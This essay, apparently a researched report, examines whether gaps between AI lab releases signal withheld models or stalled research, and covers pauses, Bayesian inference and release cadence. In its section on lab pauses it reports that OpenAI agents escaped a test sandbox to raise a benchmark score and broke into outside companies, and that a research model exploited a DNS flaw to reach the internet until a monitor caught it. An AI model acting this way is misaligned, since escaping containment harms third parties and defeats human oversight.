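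Raschka takes the same chart as support for his view that pretraining never plateaued and only got less attention than reinforcement learning. His reading is closer to thezvi's than it sounds. As Raschka argues, GPT-4.5 is good evidence that a larger run could still produce a better base model in early 2025. But most of the models people used that year had base models little better than GPT-4's, as thezvi points out. The wall reports described what had happened to OpenAI's products, and many readers mistook this for a limit on what pretraining could do.

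There is reason for some caution about the chart because OpenAI made all the measurements itself and admits that it had little held-out data. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though thezvi doubts it. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, when it introduced GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so without a correction some real improvement wouldn't show up in the scores, and the flat stretch may be less flat than it looks.

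Pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3. At the launch of GPT-5.5, Pachocki called recent AI progress "surprisingly slow" and predicted much larger gains. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model came from two years of research. Pachocki has since attributed the rapid improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and spending on computing, and only partly to automation. Much of the work behind it must therefore have happened while OpenAI's base models appeared not to be improving, so a period without visible progress is poor evidence that a lab's research is failing.

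### Pauses that the labs chose

OpenAI and Anthropic have announced several deliberate slowdowns since the summer of 2026. These affected different stages of the work, and one of them, Anthropic's hold on general releases, is strictly speaking a case of withholding models rather than slowing their development.

| Company and period | What stopped or moved | For how long | Next flagship launch |
|---|---|---|---|
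| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning for models close to release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks for the first; the largest run waited until 28 August | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Fable 5.1, 1 September |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November |
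| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | None by 30 November |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November 2026 | General release of new frontier models | Until safeguards against misuse improve | None by 30 November |

OpenAI's first pause followed a security failure in July. While trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers) escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *Path to Astra* describes a pause in reinforcement learning. OpenAI released Astra six days after restarting the largest run, so outsiders had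 no long gap to interpret.

In the second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model in training exploited a mistake in the company's DNS settings (DNS is the internet's system for looking up addresses) and got limited access to the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model contacted an outside chatbot and was caught by another model that OpenAI used as a monitor. unwire.hk dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* says it lasted 11 days. Both draw on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement published on 18 November. The evidence therefore comes from OpenAI itself, but a company's admission that its model got past its security is more believable than a boast would be.

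Those 11 days make up about 15% of the 75 days between Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra during that gap, and an outsider who knew only the two launch dates could not have told how much each decision contributed to the delay. The new rules may have a longer-lasting effect. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to IT之家, the company accepts that such measures slow its releases. The gaps between OpenAI's releases could therefore get longer even if its research is going well.

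Anthropic made a similar decision in the summer. In a post on 31 August, it said that for several weeks it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Fable 5.1 came out the next day and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Between those launches, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Anyone judging Anthropic by its September launches would have thought it was speeding up.

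### What Anthropic moved to January

Amodei announced a larger step on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says companies should slow down enough to proceed safely. Its passage about Anthropic's own model, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says the company delayed pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if needed.

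Within hours, some outlets confused the delay in training with a delay in release. CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* (2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed the model's release until January 2027. Nolan (2026) correctly describes a training delay, but the article's headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, refers to a release. A model that starts pretraining in January can't be released that month, so the delay would affect a launch later in 2027.

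The confusion is understandable because Anthropic had also paused releases. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* lists the hold on general release separately from the pretraining delay. The hold lasts until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. If customers get no new frontier model from Anthropic this winter, the hold is the likely cause, and the company may have finished models it hasn't released. The six-week pretraining delay would show up in releases months later, when outsiders may have forgotten it or found another explanation for the gap.

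It is hard to know how much the pretraining delay slowed Anthropic. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside had seen the original November date and nobody will see the day pretraining starts. But it also notes that Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic delayed something.

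The movement of staff is better evidence of a real slowdown, because it takes people away from developing models and would be hard to fake in front of employees. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and was moving more than 100 others. That could slow the company for much longer than six weeks. However, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller in-house research continued during the delay. Researchers may use the time to find a better way to train the model and make up some of the lost progress.

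A company can also slow from its recent pace and still be moving faster than it was a year ago. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would lose as much improvement as it would have lost in 12 weeks the year before. The actual loss should be smaller because only one part of the work has stopped.

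Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. This is a short version of the legal waiting period that Amodei proposes, and it would slow research without necessarily delaying any release.

Investors did not treat the announcement as a sign of trouble. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock at the close, so part of the rise may have been unrelated to the essay.

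### How often were outsiders right?

People had reason to suspect technical or organisational trouble behind four of the gaps. They were right about Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI's Orion, while the case of Google's shelved model is unresolved. Many who were right about Orion also concluded, wrongly, that AI progress as a whole had stalled, because they were watching pretraining while OpenAI was making its gains elsewhere. Only Google seems to have caught up with its next release, and the evidence for that is thin. Meta's Muse Spark and DeepSeek's V4 brought those labs closer to their rivals, and GPT-4.5 mattered less than the reasoning models OpenAI was already selling.

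Three of the four outside guesses were right, but they are weak evidence that anyone can read a release schedule well, because in all three cases reporters had sources who described the trouble while it was going on. Without those leaks, the public would have seen only a gap with several possible explanations. No outside guesses about the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are available to check, since the companies disclosed the pauses themselves and the launches around them showed little sign of them.

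The sample is also selective. Outsiders know these gaps were slowdowns because a failed project leaked or a company disclosed a pause. If a lab quietly dropped a bad training run and replaced it within a few months, outsiders would see no gap. The count also leaves out false alarms, in which people thought a lab was stuck and it then released something excellent. With only four cases, changing one verdict would change the success rate by 25 percentage points.

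## How can outsiders tell a held-back model from a stalled one?

When outsiders guessed correctly that a lab was stuck, reporters had sources inside the lab. Without a leak, outsiders have to weigh clues that fit more than one explanation. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, helps them work out how much each clue should count.

The rule is simplest with odds. Someone who thinks a lab is twice as likely to be withholding a model as to have stagnated gives odds of 2 to 1. When a new observation comes in, that person multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is under one explanation than under the other:

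odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if the lab is withholding ÷ probability of the observation if it has stagnated)

If labs with a held-back model and labs with a stalled one would produce an observation equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation doesn't change the odds, however dramatic it seems.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose an outsider starts with a probability of 0.3 that a lab is withholding a model, 0.3 that it has stagnated and 0.4 that something else is going on, such as a deliberate slowdown or ordinary testing. The lab then goes six months without a new flagship. The outsider thinks a gap that long has a probability of 0.5 if the lab is withholding, 0.6 if it has stagnated and 0.2 otherwise. Later, mathematicians confirm a new result from one of the lab's unreleased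 models. The outsider gives that a probability of 0.4 if the lab is withholding, 0.05 if it has stagnated and 0.1 otherwise.

| Explanation | At the start | Chance of the gap | After the gap | Chance of the result | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.4 | 0.78 |
| Stagnation | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Something else | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

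The outsider gets the middle column by multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the gap, which gives 0.15, 0.18 and 0.08. Dividing each by their sum, 0.41, turns them back into probabilities. The gap made both withholding and stagnation more likely and everything else less likely. But it only moved the odds of withholding to stagnation from 1:1 to 5:6, so the outsider still has almost no basis for choosing between them.

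The mathematical result distinguishes withholding from stagnation much better. A withholding lab is eight times as likely as a stagnating one to produce it (0.4 ÷ 0.05), so the odds of withholding rise from 5:6 to about 6.7:1, a probability of 0.87.

If no such result appears, the probability of withholding falls from 0.37 to 0.27, because the chances of seeing no result are 0.6, 0.95 and 0.9. So hearing nothing is also evidence, though weaker than a result would be.

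People who start with different views can look at the same evidence and still disagree:

| Starting view | Withholding, stagnation, other | Withholding after the gap | Withholding after the gap and the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Expects labs to get stuck | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Expects labs to keep secrets | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

The answer also depends on how likely people think the evidence is. A stagnating lab might get an impressive result by spending heavily on a model only slightly better than its public one. Raising the chance of that from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers the undecided person's final probability that the lab is withholding a model from 0.78 to 0.58.

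Realistic starting probabilities that a lab is holding a model back are hard to find. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), the interview study described earlier, also covers why people expected labs to keep or release models that can do AI research. Participants in 12 of the 25 interviews mentioned keeping an advantage over competitors as a reason to withhold them, and participants in 10 mentioned limited computing power. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries, in which case a lab could gain more by using a model than by renting it out. But financial pressure to release also came up in 10 interviews. A startup founder thought people overrate the chance of secrecy, because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year". Three participants expected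 labs to differ on this, which is a good reason to start with different probabilities for different labs. These were forecasts from 2025 about one kind of model, so they don't give a general rate of withholding.

Past cases are another rough guide. The longest known hold, for o1, lasted at most about ten months, while Meta and DeepSeek took 12 and 16 months to overcome their problems. A gap of more than ten months should therefore count as stronger evidence of stagnation than a gap of six months, though this rests on very few cases.

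### Clues that arrive during a gap

A checked result from an unreleased model is probably the best clue that a lab is holding a model back, because it is hard to fake. As with the Riemann proof, though, some of the credit may belong to a skilled mathematician or a large computing budget. People can also count the same evidence twice. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and its 722 manuscripts came from one model, so the manuscripts added little evidence for anyone already convinced by the proof that the model existed.

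Leaks sometimes reveal a model before its developer is ready to discuss it. WaveSpeedAI's *Claude Mythos Opus 5 Leak*, a blog post from a company that sells access to AI models, says that in late March 2026 a security researcher found internal Anthropic documents in an exposed data store. Anthropic reportedly confirmed that it had finished training a model called Claude Mythos and that selected partners were trying it. If so, the first public sign of the model came before the system card of 7 April. When a company confirms a leak like this, stagnation becomes very unlikely. An unconfirmed leak deserves less weight, partly because someone on a failing project may wrongly assume that the whole lab is struggling.

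Labs also test models in public without naming them. On the website LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In late April 2024 a strong model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared there, and some people guessed it was GPT-5. About two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-4o and confirmed it had been testing versions of it on the site under similar names. An anonymous model is therefore evidence that a lab hasn't stalled, but it usually means a launch is near, so it is poor evidence that the lab is holding a model back for long. The version on the site may also differ from the one released. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, and that version ranked far above the one people could download.

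Restricted access is stronger evidence that a model works, because people outside the lab are using it. But those users may not know why everyone else has to wait. If the lab warns that the model is dangerous, outsiders can easily accept that as the whole explanation, even when the lab is also short of chips. Restricted access can also be an ordinary step before general release, and for GPT-6 Astra it was due to last only days.

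An unusually strong small model is more ambiguous. The lab may have distilled it from a better unreleased model, but small models also improve without one. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, guessed in January 2025 that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and said that running costs fall for the same reasons. At that rate, matching an old model after 15 months would cost about 5.7 times less (4^1.25). Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost customers about ten times less. That drop is larger than the trend predicts, but prices only roughly track costs, and a gap of that size can be explained without a secret model. Even when the lab did distill from a larger model, that model may be a disappointment, like Meta's Behemoth.

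Outsiders should judge a gap between releases partly by what competitors are doing. If rivals keep launching better models, a lab loses customers every week that it holds a good one back, so a long gap is more likely to mean stagnation. A lab that is well ahead can wait with less risk. When several labs slow down together, they may share a problem. NDTV's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, a reprint of the November 2024 Bloomberg report, attributed the labs' difficulties to a shortage of new, high-quality training data and the enormous cost of larger models. OpenAI's Orion had done badly on programming questions unlike those in its training, partly because there wasn't enough code to train it on. A shared problem may still affect only one method of improving models, as it did that autumn.

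### Clues that come only with the next release

Outsiders can compare the size of the next jump in capability with the length of the gap before it. If a lab's best model improves by 12 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, eight months of normal progress should add about 8 points. An 8-point gain after an eight-month gap therefore fits a lab that kept improving its models in private and then released its newest one. A gain of 2 or 3 points looks more like stagnation. But a lab would also show a small gain if it finished a model early in the gap and released it six months later while holding back a newer one. And a very large gain could come from a lab that was stuck for most of the gap and then found a better method.

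Dates in the system card, when the lab provides them, are more useful. If staff used the finished model for most of the gap between releases, the lab was withholding it. If they got it only a few weeks before launch, the delay came earlier in development. The dates only explain a past delay, but outsiders can use them to check their earlier guess and choose better starting probabilities for the next gap.

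### When silence is bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) show when buyers should take a seller's silence as a bad sign. Both consider sellers who know the quality of their products and can prove it. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If every seller stays silent, buyers pay the average, 50. A seller whose product is worth more than 50 can then earn more by proving it. Once those sellers do, the silent ones average only 25, so sellers above 25 prove their quality too. The silent average falls to 12.5, and this continues until only the very worst sellers have no reason to speak. Buyers can then assume that a silent seller's product is very bad.

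A lab with an excellent unreleased model would want investors, customers and potential recruits to know about it. For example, OpenAI announced its olympiad result and Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos Preview, although neither model was available to the public. A lab that releases nothing for months and shows no results therefore probably has no excellent model.

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) shows that the argument weakens when disclosure is costly. Suppose proving quality costs a seller 20. If every seller below some level t stays silent, buyers will pay silent sellers t/2. The seller at t gains nothing by speaking when t − 20 = t/2, so t is 40. Everyone below 40 stays silent, including many sellers whose products are mediocre rather than terrible.

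Disclosing a model can harm an AI lab much more than the cost of running a test would. Rivals may learn that an approach works and copy it, customers may stop buying the current model while they wait for the next, and a government may step in. The harm is likely to be greater for better models, whereas the seller's cost in the example was always 20. A lab with an outstanding model may therefore stay silent while a lab with a merely good one advertises it.

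Ronald Dye found another exception in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Even if disclosure is free, sellers can get away with silence when buyers don't know whether they have any news to disclose. Suppose a share p of sellers know their quality and the rest don't. Those who know it stay silent if it is below this level:

100 × (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p

If three-quarters of sellers know their quality, the level is about 33. Half of the silent sellers are hiding a poor product, and the other half don't know their product's quality. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they pay both 33. If 96% of sellers know their quality, the level falls to about 17, because buyers have much less reason to believe that a silent seller doesn't know.

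Two months after a launch, a lab's next model is quite likely still in training, so the lab has no news to share and outsiders can infer little from its silence. Ten months after a launch, the lab almost certainly knows how its latest attempts have gone. If it still says nothing, and disclosure would do it little harm, outsiders should consider it more likely that the lab has stalled.

The economists also assumed that sellers can't lie. A machine-checked proof and a statement in a share prospectus both come close to meeting that condition. A chief executive's remark that something amazing is coming doesn't, so it should barely change anyone's estimate.

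### Georgy Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred from a silence in scientific journals that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. Soviet nuclear research largely stopped when Germany invaded in 1941, and Flyorov joined the army. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he happened to get hold of recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. The New York Review of Books reports that he had already failed to persuade colleagues and officials to restart research when he wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

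Flyorov's inference worked because he knew how much other physicists would normally have published. They had produced about a hundred papers on nuclear fission in the year after its discovery, and important questions remained open, so they were unlikely to have run out of things to study. Physicists at many universities had also gone silent at the same time, and although one research group can get stuck, it is hard to see why all of them would get stuck together.

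He had to consider other explanations. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, says that the lack of any American response to a Soviet discovery helped convince the Soviets that America had a bomb project. It adds that Americans had another reason not to respond, Stalin's 1939 pact with Hitler. That could explain why they ignored a Soviet paper, but not why they stopped publishing their own. War work could have taken physicists away from the subject, as it had in the Soviet Union. But American physicists had begun holding back fission papers in 1940, well before the United States entered the war in December 1941. The likelihood ratio was high because a secret project explained the missing papers much better than anything else did.

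Flyorov could tell that there was a project, but not how far it had got. When he wrote his letter, the first nuclear reactor was still eight months from working. According to The New York Review of Books, the letter alone probably would not have made a difference, because the Soviet government also had spies. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian says that a British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow in October 1941. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected disinformation, partly because his British spies' reports seemed too good. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, after news of German work had arrived by another route. Flyorov's evidence was less open to this suspicion, because a gap in dozens of journals is much harder to fake than a report.

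Outsiders watching a single AI lab rarely have such a clear idea of what is normal. A lab may release only a few flagship models a year, and it keeps many of its methods private even when nothing unusual is happening. The closest parallel to the missing fission papers would be if several labs suddenly stopped publishing on a subject they had all covered regularly.

### Was Claude 3.5 Opus a failure or a teacher?

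In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 in three sizes, the largest called Opus. In June it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the middle size of the next generation, and said 3.5 Opus would follow later that year. 3.5 Opus did not come out that year, and a July 2026 note in PromptLayer's *Everything we know* (2024) still describes it as unreleased. Outsiders developed two explanations: either the model had disappointed Anthropic, or it had worked so well that Anthropic used it to train a cheaper one.

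The evidence for disappointment came mainly from a November 2024 Bloomberg report, in which two people familiar with the matter said Anthropic had run into difficulties with 3.5 Opus. One said the model did better than the older Opus on tests, but not by as much as it should have, given its size and what it cost to build and run. By October, people had also noticed that Anthropic had removed "coming soon" from some of its web pages. A spokesperson called this a marketing decision to show only models that were available and had benchmark results. Amodei said in a podcast that Anthropic still planned to release the model, but he wouldn't give a date.

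Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) gave the other explanation in *Scaling Laws* on 11 December. They said that 3.5 Opus had trained well and improved as much as its size predicted. Instead of selling it, Anthropic had used it to write training data for an updated 3.5 Sonnet and to score that model's answers during reinforcement learning. Customers thus got a much better Sonnet that was no more expensive to run, and Anthropic had little reason to sell the bigger model. The October update did raise Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 33% to 49%. But better training data from elsewhere could have produced the same gain, and Patel and colleagues didn't say how they knew that Opus was involved.

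Amodei seemed to deny the rumour about Opus in January 2025, when he wrote that no larger or more expensive model had played any part in training 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* treated this as a denial. But he may have meant only the first version of Sonnet, released in June 2024, whereas Patel and colleagues were writing about the October update. He said that Sonnet's training had taken place 9 to 12 months earlier, between about January and April 2024, which fits the first version. Or he may have meant both, because he was comparing DeepSeek's model with the Sonnet that Anthropic was then selling. His denial should still count for more than an unsourced claim, since he knew the answer and many of his employees could have contradicted him.

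Both accounts involve cost. The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything* points out that Bloomberg's source was complaining about performance relative to cost, and Patel and colleagues thought Anthropic held the model back because of cost. The accounts disagree about whether 3.5 Opus was as good as a model of its size should have been. Anthropic would probably have removed the words from its website in either case, so their absence can't settle that disagreement.

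Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* suggested that both explanations could be partly true, and that if Anthropic had a dramatically better model, it would have sold it at a high price. Anthropic's later behaviour supports the second point. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 at five times the price of Claude Sonnet 4, so it was willing to sell a large, expensive model when it thought customers would pay. It could have done the same with 3.5 Opus if that model had been far better than the October Sonnet.

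Most likely, 3.5 Opus worked but wasn't good enough to justify the cost of running it. Whether it helped train the October Sonnet is still unclear, and Amodei's denial is the best evidence that it didn't. Anthropic was holding back a working model, but it had also stalled in a sense, because an expensive attempt to build a better model had yielded too little. Someone applying Bayes' rule to a case like this should therefore give a separate probability to a working model that isn't worth selling.

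## Are models being released faster, and does that mean research is faster?

OpenAI and Anthropic release new models several times as often as they did in 2024, but the average release is a smaller improvement than before. The best public models have improved at a fairly steady rate since late 2024, so the more frequent releases don't imply that the labs' research is moving much faster.

### How often each developer releases a model

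In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 releases of major text and reasoning models by seven labs between March 2023 and July 2026. He included small version updates and treated models launched on the same day as one release. Together, the labs went from one release every 38 days in 2023 to one every 8 days in the first half of 2026. Segreto notes that much of that change came from more labs joining in. Seven labs that each release a model every 56 days will together average one every 8 days.

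The gaps between releases at individual labs are more informative, but they depend on what counts as a release. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts only distinct frontier models and major new versions. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity* uses a much broader list and compares each developer's release rate over the latest 90 days, up to November 2026, with its overall rate.

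| Developer | Average gap in 2024, 2025 and early 2026 (Segreto) | Releases in the year to June 2026 (SwiftAlerts) | Models a month, overall and in the latest 90 days (LM Market Cap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 116, 55, 29 days | 6 | 2.1, 2.7 |
| OpenAI | 103, 52, 35 days | 5 | 2.4, 6.7 |
| Google | — | 4 | — |
| DeepSeek | — | 2 | 0.7, 1.7 |
| Meta | — | 0 | 3.0, 2.3 |

Six releases a year is one every two months, so Anthropic appears to release models twice as fast in Segreto's count as in the stricter one. Both counts also list no Meta release after Llama 4, although Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026.

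The total number of releases seems to have levelled off. Tunguz (2026), in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, found that major labs had released about 20 models a month since November 2025, with no upward trend by August. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report that warns of possible errors, counts 21 models from ten labs in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. The labs released 55 more by the end of July 2026. At that pace they would release about 94 over the full year, an increase of about 12%, compared with 53% the year before. Segreto compares whole-year averages, so his shorter gaps for 2026 are compatible with this if most of the increase came late in 2025.

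### Releases multiplied by gain

Release counts leave out how much better each model is. A simple identity connects the two:

capability gained per year = releases per year × average gain per release

A gain of 15 ECI points a year, for example, could come from five releases of 3 points or fifteen releases of 1 point.

Epoch AI publishes a table of models with release dates and ECI scores, which is enough to calculate both parts of the identity. In the 1 September 2026 version, 12 models raised the record score after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. GPT-5's release divides the time since then into two periods of similar length.

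| Period | Days | New records | Records per year | Average gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 to 7 August 2025 | 329 | 5 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 14.8 |
| 7 August 2025 to 9 June 2026 | 306 | 7 | 8.3 | 1.8 | 14.9 |

New records came about 50% more often in the second period, but each one added about a third less, so the yearly gain hardly changed.

The near-perfect match is partly luck. If the second period ended with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, its rate would be 16.5 points a year. If it ran to 13 August, the date of the last release in the table, the rate would be 12.3, because no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by then. According to Epoch AI, a straight line through all the record-setting models rises 14 points a year. None of these figures suggests that progress sped up along with the releases.

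The same calculation works for a single lab if it includes only the releases that raised the lab's own best score. Each cell in this table gives the number of such releases, their average gain and their total gain. Because of rounding, the total may differ slightly from the product of the other two numbers.

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 1 January to 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 × 3.3 = 16.5 | 5 × 2.5 = 12.4 | 3 × 2.2 = 6.6 |
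| Anthropic | 3 × 4.4 = 13.2 | 5 × 3.1 = 15.7 | 4 × 3.1 = 12.5 |
| Google | 3 × 6.1 = 18.2 | 4 × 4.5 = 17.9 | 2 × 2.0 = 4.1 |

OpenAI beat its own best score five times in 2024 and five times in 2025, and in August it was on course for about five in 2026. Segreto reports that the average gap between OpenAI's releases fell by two-thirds over the same years. The two counts use different rules, but together they suggest that most of OpenAI's extra releases did not beat its best existing model. Anthropic's figures differ from OpenAI's and are the best evidence in the table for a real speed-up.

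### Seventeen record-holders in 28 months

GPT-4 held the top ECI score for 352 days. Epoch AI counted 17 more leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, and they stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. Of those 17, o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times. But according to the September table, eight of those changes were OpenAI replacing one of its own models, so the lead passed between companies only nine times.

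Closer competition can shorten leads even when no lab is improving faster. Suppose one lab has no serious rivals and releases a model every January that scores 12 points higher than its last. Each model leads for a year. Now suppose a second lab improves at the same rate and releases a model every July that scores halfway between the first lab's latest model and its next one. Each model now leads for only six months and beats the previous leader by 6 points, but the frontier still rises by 12 points a year.

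Some of the 17 changes may not be real improvements. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 has a 90% confidence interval from about 159 to 166, while the average new record since August 2025 has added less than 2 points. Scores also move when the index changes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven newly added benchmarks fed into the ECI. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5 in the data used to analyze lead changes, but by September Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead.

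Launches were especially frequent in the summer of 2026, but they didn't raise the top score. The September table lists at least 20 models released in the 65 days after Fable 5, none of which scored higher. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a separate index, reported in mid-July that four of its ten highest-scoring models had launched since 8 July. Fable 5 was still first on that index, but rivals had cut its lead from four points to one.

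### Why labs release models more often

Reinforcement learning has made it easier to release improvements in small steps, because a lab can keep training the same base model and release a new version whenever the results are good enough. OpenAI beat its own best score five times in 2025, gaining 12.4 points in total, even though the base models in its products that year predicted text little better than GPT-4's. TensorFeed calls GPT-5.5, from April 2026, OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5. That may be too strong, since OpenAI's own perplexity figures had started improving again with GPT-5.3.

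This change in method sped up research as well as releases. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rose by 6 ECI points a year among models without reasoning and by 14 a year once reasoning models arrived. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI split the data at April 2024 and found a rise of about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. This is good evidence that progress accelerated once, in 2024. Releases have become still more frequent since then, but progress has not accelerated again.

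Labs also sell more sizes of each model. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day, then Mini and Nano versions 12 days later. GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July in three sizes called Sol, Terra and Luna, which could count as one release or three. Even the count of ECI records includes some of these variants. OpenAI's Pro models use more computing on each answer, and o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro both set records, although together they added only 0.7 points.

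Changes in naming make the trend look steeper if you count releases by name. In October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that scored 4.3 points higher than the original but kept the old name. Claude Opus 4.7 got a new number for a gain of about 1 point over Opus 4.6. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-4o under one name in 2024, but a year later it gave GPT-5.1 its own number even though it scored slightly below GPT-5.

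Competition gives labs a reason to use all these methods. If a lab expects a rival to take the lead within weeks, it gains little by saving small improvements for one big launch. The Decoder also attributes the shorter leads to fiercer competition, with models improving in faster but smaller steps.

Segreto points out that labs can switch from rare large releases to frequent small ones only once. This is a good reason to doubt his extrapolation, in which Anthropic releases a new model every day by about 2031. To keep halving the time between releases, labs would need something else, such as faster training runs or automated research.

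### Would shorter gaps and steady jumps show compounding progress?

Segreto argues that intelligence is "genuinely compounding" if the gaps between releases keep shrinking while the gain per release stays the same. The identity supports part of this. A lab that goes from five releases a year to ten, each still worth 3 points, would really accelerate, from 15 points a year to 30. The public frontier hasn't met Segreto's condition since 2024, because the gain per release has shrunk along with the gaps.

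Anthropic comes closer, because its improvements averaged 3.1 points in both 2025 and 2026 but came more often in 2026. It gained 12.5 points in the first 225 days of 2026, a rate of about 20 a year, up from 15.7 in 2025. But Anthropic began 2026 about 5 points behind OpenAI, and catching up is usually easier than advancing the frontier. Its spending on computing was also growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. And 4.8 of the 12.5 points came from Fable 5, whose launch date depended partly on when Anthropic decided its safeguards were ready.

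Even a clear acceleration wouldn't show that AI was responsible. The AI commentator Ethan Mollick argued in June 2026 that if AI could improve itself even slightly, labs should start releasing models and products more often, and that this seemed to be happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts also found in its data that both labs were speeding up while Google, Meta and DeepSeek were not. But it warned that more money, better management or a decision to release more often could also explain this. By November the pattern was less clear. In LM Market Cap's broader count, DeepSeek's recent release rate was more than double its overall rate and Zhipu AI's was nearly double, while Anthropic's was only about 30% higher.

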